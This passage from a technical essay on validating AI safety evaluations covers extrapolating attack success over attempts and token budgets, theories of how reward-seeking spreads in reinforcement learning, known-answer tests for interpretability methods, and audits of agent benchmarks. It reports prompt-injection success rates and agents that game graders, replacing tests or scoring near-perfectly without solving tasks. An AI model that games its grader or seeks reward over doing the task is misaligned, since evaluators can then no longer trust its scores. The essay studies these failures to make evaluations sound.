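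Plateaus can mislead because p varies between scenarios. Suppose an agent breaks the rule 40% of the time in half of the scenarios and 0.1% of the time in the other half. After ten attempts at each, 50.2% of scenarios have produced at least one violation, and after twenty, 51.0%. This looks settled, but after a thousand attempts the figure is 82%. The early plateau appears because nearly all of the 40% scenarios have already produced a violation, while very few of the 0.1% scenarios have.

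Attacks on real models show a similar spread. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reports tests in which attackers hid instructions in material the model would read. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every case had the same 4.7% chance, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, so some cases were much harder to attack than others. The rate was still climbing at a hundred attempts, and we can't tell from these three figures where it would stop.

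Too few attempts can also hide a capability entirely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a blog post that collects AISI's results, describes one range, modelled on a power plant, that no model could complete in April 2026. In May, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after five attempts would have had a 17% chance of seeing no successes.

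### Larger token budgets

No theory predicts how an agent's success should depend on its *token budget*, the amount of text it may process before the harness stops it, but there are several measurements, mostly for hacking and software tasks. On its suite of narrow cyber tasks, AISI found that success rose steadily with the budget. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with at least 10 million tokens, and some of those needed up to 50 million. The latest models scored even higher with over 100 million. On public software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

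According to the same blog post, AISI wrote on April 30, 2026 that it had "not yet observed a plateau with the best models" in these scores. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, argues that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an online summary of that work, adds that older models stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done and planned badly. An evaluator who had chosen a budget by finding where an older model levelled off would have set it too low for newer models.

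Extrapolation also works worst when the score rises steadily. AISI plots budgets on a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise means that each doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the score. If the score goes from 0.62 to 0.66 to 0.70, for example, the observed order is ln(1)/ln 2 = 0, and Richardson's formula divides by zero. The score must stop rising before it reaches 1, but the measurements don't show where.

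According to the technology news site The Decoder, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a human expert would take. A fixed token limit therefore leaves scores on short tasks almost unchanged but cuts off attempts at long ones, which are usually what worries safety evaluators.

AISI nevertheless uses a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens for one of its main measures, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. The limit makes models comparable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI as saying that without the limit "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate". Even with it, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the suite's longest tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how their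 reliability would fall on longer ones.

A flat curve near 100% thus means that the test can no longer measure improvement. The same applies to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The result shows that these models can break into this network, but it sets no upper limit on which other networks they could break into.

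For a dangerous capability, an evaluator can report an unsettled score as a lower bound on what the model can do. That bound needs more care in the rule-breaking experiment, where Lee and colleagues' agents broke more rules when the harness both told them to complete the task and prompted them to continue. Because the two changes were made together, the extra working time may account for only part of the rise. To isolate the effect of working time, an experimenter could keep the instructions fixed, run the same scenarios with one, two and four times the token budget, and count unfinished tasks separately from tasks in which the agent obeyed the rule.

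### Predicting how traits spread in training

A theory of training that made numerical predictions would remove the first of Jakeman and colleagues' obstacles. The most direct attempt at one for safety-relevant behaviour is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026). It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about how to get a high reward and acts on that reasoning.

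This prediction gives only the direction of an effect. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on 10 kinds of task and another on 100, with equal compute, and compare how often each seeks reward. If the second copy did so less often over many seeds, either the prediction or the program would be wrong. But many bugs would leave the direction unchanged. If code running on four devices divided the gradient by four one time too many, both copies would learn more slowly, and the one with more varied training could still seek reward more often. An order-of-accuracy test exposes such a mistake because theory specifies the size of the change as well as its direction.

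*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post on the same question, comes closer to giving a number. In its toy model, reward-seeking takes over once the number of training environments passes a critical value, which is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. The relationship is nearly a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. If the line had a slope of −½, for example, a model that started out 100 times less likely to seek reward would need ten times as many environments before reward-seeking took over.

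To predict the slope for a real run, an experimenter would need to know how much reward-seeking helps on each task, how quickly the model learns to do it well, and how far that learning carries over to other tasks. The post also lists assumptions that its author calls strong and unrealistic, such as that every answer is either reward-seeking or not, and that skill gained without thinking about reward doesn't help a model that does think about it. The author considers testing the post's model on existing large training runs hopeless, and proposes small experiments in which researchers can set these quantities themselves.

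For now, van der Weij and colleagues' prediction about variety can be tested in a controlled comparison, but it is too loose to show that a particular run is correct. A recent disagreement shows how a more precise theory could help. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run sided more with what they had been taught their grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning, or a different kind, or the replication may contain a mistake. If a theory had predicted how far Olmo's preferences should shift, vigji could have checked whether finding no effect was surprising.

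## Testing interpretability methods where the right answer is known

When experimenters can't predict a result from theory, they can sometimes build a test case whose result they know in advance. Interpretability research needs such cases because nobody has a list of the concepts inside a real language model. If a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama produces a direction that separates deceptive texts from honest ones, that direction might represent deception, sales language or a blend of several concepts, and the experimenter has no known answer to check it against.

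Interpretability methods can be tested with something like a manufactured solution. The tester chooses the concepts, generates activations from them, gives the method only the activations, and compares its output with the chosen concepts. A correct heated-bar program must approach the chosen temperatures as its cells get smaller, but no theorem guarantees that a correct autoencoder program will approach the chosen directions, and sometimes the wrong directions give a lower loss.

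Suppose a model represents "animal" by a direction a and "dog" by a perpendicular direction d, and "dog" never appears without "animal". A text about a cat has activations a, and a text about a dog has a + d. An autoencoder with the true directions needs two coefficients of 1 for the dog text, so its sparsity penalty is 2λ. If it replaces d with the combined direction (a + d)/√2, it needs only one coefficient of √2, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. Both versions reproduce the activations exactly, so the loss is lower with the combined direction. The "animal" coefficient is then zero whenever the animal is a dog. Researchers call this *feature absorption*.

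A bad result in such a test can come from a bug in the program or a flaw in the method. Testing the program on an easier case helps to distinguish the two. If it can't recover a handful of perpendicular directions that appear independently of each other, it probably has a bug.

### Activations built from known concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate artificial activations on a large scale, in four steps.

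1. They choose 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions. At most 768 directions can be perpendicular to each other, so these overlap. The cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.
2. For each sample, they decide which concepts are present. The most common has a probability of 0.4 and the rarest 0.0005. To make some concepts tend to occur together, they draw correlated random numbers, one for each concept, and count a concept as present if its number exceeds a threshold.
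3. They impose a hierarchy on 10,880 of the concepts, arranged in 128 trees. A concept can appear only if its parent does, and at most one of a parent's four children can appear at a time, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
4. They multiply the direction of each concept present by a coefficient, typically around 4 or 5, and add the results together with a fixed offset.

Each sample contains 34 concepts on average. The autoencoder trains on 200 million of these sums without access to the directions. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. The autoencoder has only 4,096 directions of its own, fewer than the number of concepts, because researchers assume the same is true of autoencoders for language models.

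Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score recovery in two ways. They pair each learned direction with a different true one, choosing the pairs that give the largest total cosine, and report the average cosine. They also treat each coefficient as a detector for its closest concept. Suppose a concept is present in 100 samples and the coefficient is above zero in 120, including 90 of those 100. The coefficient's precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.90. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × 0.75 × 0.90/(0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82.

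None of the five designs tested came close to a perfect score. The best was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which is trained so that its first 128, first 512 and first 2,048 directions can each approximate the activations without the rest. Its F1 score peaked at about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers, trained with the right answers on the 4,096 most common concepts, averaged 0.974, so the information was present in the activations and a simple weighted sum could extract it. A rough calculation shows why a weighted sum works. A typical activation has a length of 28, so its component along an unrelated direction is about 28/√768, or 1, whereas a concept that is present adds 4 or 5 along its own direction.

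#### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Most autoencoders calculate all their coefficients at once. A *Matching Pursuit* autoencoder instead picks the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts that part, and repeats this on the remainder. It had the highest *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the approximation reproduces. But comparison with the known directions and coefficients showed that it recovered both poorly.

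Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions the concepts overlap more, which should make them harder to tell apart. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its recovery scores fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that its more flexible search exploits accidental overlaps between directions to approximate the data closely without learning the concepts. On a real model, a tester would have seen only the better approximation and might have mistaken it for progress.

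No theory predicts how quickly recovery should worsen as the overlap increases, so a bug that lowered every score by a few points would go unnoticed.

### Comparing trained autoencoders with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler artificial model, with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions and no correlation or hierarchy among them. It also made the test easier by giving the autoencoder exactly 3,200 directions and setting it to use 20 at a time, the true average number of active concepts.

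When some concepts were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a close relative, BatchTopK, learned directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of the 3,200 concepts. TopK uses exactly 20 directions for every sample, whereas BatchTopK uses an average of 20 per sample across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

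A more realistic test would be easier in one respect, though they argue it could only be harder. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each direction and its closest neighbour have a cosine similarity of about 0.35, more than twice the overlap in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion directions would overlap by less than 0.1 in 6,000 dimensions. Some of the failure could therefore come from crowding that a large model doesn't have.

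Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK again did best, but Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka to be the best of five designs, which did not include TopK. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery. Even when the right answer is known, researchers must choose how to measure the distance from it, so a ranking of designs should state the training settings and the measure used.

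#### Frozen parts

On a real model there are no true directions to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. An autoencoder has an *encoder*, which calculates the coefficients, and a *decoder*, which holds the directions. They made three baselines:

- a random decoder that stays fixed while the encoder trains
- a random encoder whose weights stay fixed while the decoder and activation thresholds train
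- a decoder that starts at random and may move, as long as each direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The table shows means and standard deviations over three seeds for BatchTopK on Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. *Probing accuracy* is how well the single most informative coefficient classifies texts, for example by topic. Guessing would score 0.5. *Causal editing* measures whether changing coefficients can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French.

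| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained autoencoders, citing baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for trained autoencoders on both. The two baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline came close to the trained autoencoders on every measure. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, the other comparisons may have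 missed real differences.

The baseline that keeps its decoder near a random start can still learn a great deal. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with a true concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations, a random direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given concept.

The random encoder is a stricter test, and it still beat guessing by 0.138, more than half of the trained autoencoder's margin of 0.221. Among over 70,000 random coefficients, some will be related to almost any topic. If the best trained coefficient in the autoencoder experiment correctly classified 80% of fresh texts as deceptive or honest, and the best coefficient from a random encoder classified 74%, training would have added six percentage points, a much weaker finding than 80% suggests. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting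 this gap for every score.

### Circuits planted in transformers

Some interpretability methods look for a *circuit*, the subset of a model's components and connections that performs a task. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Because the compiler builds the circuit, the tester knows exactly what a method should find.

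But compiled transformers differ from ordinary ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they often have more layers than they need and much longer internal vectors than usual. Their attention is also "hard", meaning each component selects particular earlier tokens instead of weighting all of them.

The 85 transformers in *InterpBench* (2024) are closer to ordinary models because each learned a known circuit through training. During training, the software replaced one component's values with those from a different input. If the component belonged to the circuit, the output had to change as the original program's would; otherwise, it had to stay the same. Training continued until every model passed both tests on all the validation data. The benchmark also includes a transformer with a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had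 proposed for GPT-2. That circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Recent methods score well on these models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on 16 planted circuits and measured how often each method scored a connection inside the circuit higher than one outside it. The median was 0.946 for a network trained on other planted circuits and 0.950 for a method fitted to each model separately.

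Even with a score of 0.95, most of the reported connections can be wrong. Suppose a model has 1,000 connections, 50 of them in the circuit, and the method's scores for connections inside and outside the circuit follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold low enough to include 40 of the 50 would also include about 65 connections outside the circuit.

High scores on planted circuits also do not show how well a method will work on an ordinary model. *MIB* (2025), another interpretability benchmark, describes tasks with known circuits as relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. A network that learns from planted circuits could pick up patterns specific to the training procedure that produced them. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with planted circuits and know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for ordinary models. *Many Circuits,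 One Mechanism* (2026) reports that each combination of search method and metric detects only part of the name-completion circuit that researchers had worked out by hand in GPT-2.

#### A score that prefers the worse circuit

When the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually judge a candidate circuit by its *faithfulness*. They keep the candidate's connections, replace the signals on all the others, and measure how closely the output probabilities match the intact model's. The replacements may be signals from another prompt, averages over many prompts, or zeros.

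In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this faithfulness score on ten InterpBench models and on four published circuits in ordinary language models. They paired circuits of equal size, and called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better score gave the intact model's answers less often on new prompts. With signals from other prompts, the score misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of altered circuits in the ordinary models.

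Zeros produced much worse rankings. In one task, a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" and has to choose a later year. The misranking rate there rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, about what random ranking would give. In the misranked pairs, the preferred circuit gave acceptable answers 25.5 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit. Zeros probably cause misranking by putting the remaining components in conditions that never occur in the intact model. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected misranked pairs, 96 became correctly ranked.

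Their standard of comparison isn't fully independent, because they also replaced signals when they measured the answers on new prompts. The planted circuits do score well by this standard, giving the intact model's answers at least 97% of the time. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in the ordinary models, the faithfulness score misranked 13–24% of pairs, even when the replacement signals came from other prompts. Researchers who use a faithfulness score to search for circuits should therefore avoid replacing signals with zeros, and should check the highest-scoring circuit on new prompts.

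### Testing the scores themselves

Autoencoder research has the same difficulty. Designers compare new versions using SAEBench, a standard suite that scores autoencoders indirectly on real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench tests.

*Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. The software sets the coefficients most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* uses one classifier for each of several professions. The software sets the coefficients most important for one classifier to zero and measures how much more that classifier's performance drops than the others'. Both tests set 10 coefficients to zero by default, but the suite also reports results for numbers from 2 to 500.

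#### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin ran every test five times on one fixed autoencoder, changing only the seed, so any variation in a test's scores was noise in the test. Chanin then used the standard deviation of each test's five scores to calculate the smallest difference between two autoencoders that running the test once on each can establish.

Suppose the autoencoders are equally good and each score has a true standard deviation σ. The variance of the difference between two independent scores is σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. If σ were known, 95% of differences would lie within 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard deviations of zero. But s is only an estimate from five runs and may be too low. Student's t-distribution allows for this. With five runs there are four degrees of freedom, and 1.96 becomes 2.776. The threshold is therefore

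2.776 × √2 × s = 3.93s.

| Test | Mean | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 coefficients | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 coefficient | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 coefficients | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 coefficients | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 coefficients | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

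For targeted probe perturbation with 50 coefficients, a single run of each of two autoencoders can distinguish them only if one scores almost twice as high as the other. Repeating the runs lowers the difference needed. With S runs of each autoencoder, their mean scores must differ by at least t × s × √(2/S), where s is the standard deviation between runs and t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. That is 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. (Chanin's text gives about 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula.) The noise also varied by up to about a factor of two between autoencoders, so testers should measure s on their own autoencoders.

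#### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin also scored four autoencoders repeatedly while they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Their approximations and probing accuracy improved steadily. But scores for targeted probe perturbation got worse for all four whenever it removed 50 or more coefficients, and scores for spurious correlation removal got worse for two of the four even at the standard setting of 10. For one of these two, the spurious correlation removal score fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, twice the smallest reliable difference in the table, so someone who trusted that score would have stopped training early.

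This check assumes only that training improves an autoencoder on the whole, so it doesn't require a known answer. That assumption could fail, since the loss is sometimes lower for the wrong directions. Chanin therefore also tested the scores on SynthSAEBench, where the true quality of each autoencoder is known.

#### Perfect and degraded controls

One control was a perfect autoencoder, with the first 4,096 true directions and exactly correct coefficients. At the standard setting, spurious correlation removal gave it a lower score than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. This is as if a program for calculating a solver's error gave a larger error for the exact temperatures than for an approximate solution.

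Trained autoencoders that recovered the true directions better tended to get a higher value of this score with 10 coefficients removed (rank correlation +0.65), but a lower one with 500 removed (−0.64). For targeted probe perturbation at the standard setting, the correlation with recovery was about zero.

Chanin also made two degraded copies of a real autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One had its directions shuffled, so that each coefficient was paired with the wrong direction. The other had random weights but used about as many directions at a time as the original. In the automatic labelling test, one language model describes the texts that activate a coefficient, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it.

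| Test | Original | Directions shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 5 coefficients | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automatic labelling | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the directions made no difference to probing or labelling, because these tests use only the coefficients. Korznikov and colleagues tested an autoencoder with a random decoder, but its coefficients came from a trained encoder. Its probing accuracy of 0.692 therefore doesn't show whether learned directions are better than random ones.

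In the autoencoder experiment, an experimenter may find that a coefficient classifies deceptive texts well and then try to make the model more honest by subtracting the coefficient's direction from the model's activations. The classification result doesn't support that step, because it would have been the same whatever direction was paired with the coefficient. The experimenter needs to test whether changing the activations changes what the model does.

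Spurious correlation removal scores were correctly near zero for the two broken autoencoders, but too low for the perfect one. A tester therefore needs both degraded and perfect controls.

#### How a seed can choose the winner

Suppose the true scores of two autoencoders on targeted probe perturbation, with 50 coefficients removed, are 0.104 and 0.084. With the measured s of 0.021, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 0.030, so the worse autoencoder will score higher in about 25% of comparisons. Averaging five runs of each reduces that to about 7%.

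Those calculations treat the autoencoders as fixed, but comparing two designs requires training both, which adds more noise. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in one setting, with three seeds each. On nine of 34 scores, a different variant came first with each seed. Those nine included the scores from both unreliable tests at their standard settings.

The count of nine is weak evidence by itself, as Chanin acknowledges. If the scores were pure noise, three different variants out of the four would win with probability 3/4 × 2/4 = 37.5%, or on about 13 of the 34 scores. The sources of variance are more informative for probing with one coefficient on five datasets: the choice of variant accounted for 5% of the variance in the scores, the training seed for 71%, and fluctuations during training for 24%. A researcher who trained each variant once would mostly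 have been comparing seeds, and scoring the same autoencoders again would not have helped.

The variant had a clear effect on only seven of the 34 scores, where Chanin defined a clear effect as one explaining more than 20% of the variance. Four of the seven are among the suite's reconstruction measures. Those are the steadiest scores available, but the Matching Pursuit results show that good reconstruction can accompany poor recovery of the concepts. Of the other scores, Chanin found probing on 113 datasets the most reliable, and recommends against using spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation.

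### If concepts are not directions

The main objection to artificial activations is that building them requires assuming what the experiment should test. In SynthSAEBench, every concept is a direction, and its strength is a single number. A real model might represent some concepts differently. For example, if it placed the days of the week around a circle, no single direction would represent Tuesday. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this, and add that nobody knows how many concepts a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. Real activations may also have properties that nobody has thought to include in artificial ones.

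They reply that the benchmark sets a minimum standard. Autoencoders search for directions, so a design that fails when every concept is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. The failures also weaken a common explanation for autoencoders' poor results on language models, that some concepts aren't directions, because the same problems appear in the benchmark without any such concepts.

This reply works only if the artificial case is no harder than reality in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues' 100-dimensional space is crowded, which is a reason to doubt their 7–9% figure. That doubt doesn't extend to the gap between the autoencoders and the ordinary classifiers in SynthSAEBench, because both worked from the same activations.

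Success in an artificial test is weaker evidence than failure. TopK's 99.9% recovery came from a test in which the concepts were independent and equally common, and the right settings were supplied in advance. On Gemma-2-2B, partly random versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the artificial set-up. But they also argue that these scores can't show whether an autoencoder has learned real concepts. If so, they can't show that TopK failed to learn them either, so its quality on a real model remains unknown.

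Researchers can use labelled examples to approximate a known answer on a real model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for GPT-2's name-completion task, where they knew which concepts mattered, such as which name appears twice. They calculated a set of directions from the labelled examples and compared sparse autoencoders against it. Newer designs, including TopK, were competitive with the labelled directions at separating the concepts and controlling the model's output. An autoencoder can do well in this comparison by finding different directions that are equally useful.

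An experimenter looking for deception could also calculate a direction from labelled texts, but its accuracy would depend on those texts. If every deceptive text in the set were a sales pitch, the direction might represent sales language, and an autoencoder that had found a separate direction for deception could score worse than one that had not.

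## Testing a safety evaluation with known answers and planted behaviours

Known answers are easier to produce for a safety evaluation than for an interpretability method. In the rule-breaking experiment, a tester can replace the model with a short script that releases a payment with one signature. If the harness doesn't record a violation, it has a fault.

Some widely used benchmarks fail tests this simple. τ-bench gives agents customer-service tasks such as changing airline bookings. Some tasks contain requests that the agent should refuse, and the benchmark scores these by checking that nothing in the environment has changed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

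### Five checks on a harness

A tester can verify a harness like any other program, using five checks.

1. Run a *reference solution*, a scripted set of correct actions. It must pass.
2. Run an agent that does nothing. It must fail.
3. Run a script that commits a known violation. The harness must flag it.
4. Label a sample of transcripts by hand and count how often the grader agrees with the labels.
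5. Before each run, compare the environment with its specification, including software versions, permissions, time limits, network access and files left over from earlier runs.

*Anchor* (2026) reports the first two checks for 300 tasks in business software. On every task, the reference solution got full marks and doing nothing got zero. *Veritas* (2026) found problems in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. In its test environment, the reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more, and the environment for one other task did not build. An agent's failure on any of those 33 tasks would not be evidence about the agent.

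The rule-breaking experiment needs different scripts, because an agent can't finish the task without breaking a rule and an idle agent never breaks one. The reference script should do the permitted work, stop, and report the missing signature, and the harness should record an unfinished task with no violation. The harness should put the idle agent in a separate category, because otherwise the model that does the least work will look the safest.

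The tester should script several kinds of violation, such as using the payment tool and editing the payment record directly. The harness should not count a payment with two signatures as a violation. The tester can also script violations in 40 of 100 runs and check that the harness reports 40%.

A task's grader needs to pass the reference solution, but that check is not enough. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reference scripts do not always follow the routes an agent may find. Beam's developers therefore built an agent that tried to get full marks with wrong or incomplete solutions, and removed every task on which it succeeded.

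Another method is to damage the reference solution, for instance by deleting lines, and check whether the tests reject it. *Veritas* did this on the 33 Terminal-Bench tasks with a working reference. The official tests rejected 89 of the 133 altered solutions and accepted 44. But 34 of those 44 still met every requirement, so the tests had wrongly accepted only ten, on six tasks. Without checking the accepted solutions against the requirements, a tester would have greatly overestimated the number of faults in the tests.

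#### Scoring the grader

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models independently labelled every run. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. The benchmarks were wrong about 23 runs (15.3%). The agent had succeeded in 16 of these, and the task was broken in the other seven. The error rate was zero on one benchmark and nearly 22% on two others, so a tester can't assume that one benchmark's error rate applies to another.

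Because Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, they could not find runs that the benchmarks had wrongly scored as successes. A safety tester who reads only flagged transcripts will likewise find false alarms but no missed violations. Testers should therefore also sample transcripts that the grader passed.

In the honesty experiment, the tester should label answers from both models, because training on bad medical advice might change a model's style and therefore the grader's error rate. Suppose both models lie in 40% of answers, but the grader catches 90% of one model's lies and 70% of the other's. The reported rates will be 36% and 28%, an eight-point difference caused entirely by the grader.

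### Audits of agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues made a checklist from their experience and earlier reports of faults, then applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven of them, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. There were also seven in which agents could pass tasks without the ability being tested, or fail them despite having it. The table shows some of the largest effects, including one from an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which Zhu and colleagues helped to repair.

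| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes tasks that the agent should refuse | An idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, programming jobs | Agents can replace the tests | 100% is possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench, GPU programs | Tests vary the input's values but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | Grader looks for an attack command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
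| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

In a test of a dangerous capability, an error like OSWorld's is the more worrying kind, because it could make a capable model look harmless. Such errors can be large. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, rose from 42% to 95% after changes to the grading and the agent software. The original grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. Part of the rise came from making the agent software less restrictive.

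A reference solution can't expose every unfair test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 programming problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. The reference solution passes such a test because it uses that name. To find the fault, a tester needs a second correct solution by someone who has not seen the first.

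OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, which makes the rate for the whole benchmark at least 16%. Three experts had reviewed each of the 500 problems before the benchmark's release in 2024. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) argues from evidence like this that a single human review is not enough for a benchmark's lifetime.

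Deliberately attacking benchmarks reveals still more flaws. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used coding agents to look for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. The agents found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. Repeatedly attacking and repairing four benchmarks then reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. The same tool made the attacks and judged the repairs, so a different attacker might still find flaws it missed.

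Without such a tool, a tester can still look for suspicious patterns. Zhu and colleagues investigated one CVE-Bench attack because agents succeeded at it too consistently, and found an unintended shortcut that had raised success rates by 10 points. At the other extreme, Anthropic says a score of zero over many attempts usually means the task is broken. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) recommends running five attempts at a time and reading the failures to see what they have in common. If all five agents wrote a correct file to a folder that the grader didn't check, the task is unfair rather than hard.

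### Seeding faults in the harness

To estimate how many faults the checks miss, someone can put known faults into copies of the harness, one per copy, and count how many the checks catch. As in Salari and Knupp's blind test, one person should choose the faults and another should run the checks, and at least one copy should have no new fault. Here are six faults someone could seed in the payment scenario.

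| Seeded fault | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| Payment tool always returns an error | Known violation: the script can't release the payment |
| Scorer reads the log before the last action appears in it | Known violation: the harness misses it |
| Harness doesn't reset the payment record between runs | Reference solution: the harness reports a violation it didn't commit |
| Grader counts a plan to break the rule as a violation | Labelled transcripts |
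| Prompt leaves out the finance procedure | Comparison with the specification |
| Harness scores crashed runs as compliant | None |

The scripts can't detect the missing finance procedure because they don't read it. All five checks miss the last fault, so the tester should add a script designed to crash.

Suppose the checks catch 17 of 20 seeded faults, or 85%, and also find six real ones. If real faults are as easy to catch as seeded ones, the harness had about 6/0.85 = 7 real faults, so about one remains. With only 20 seeded faults, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 62% to 97%. At 62%, nearly four real faults would remain.

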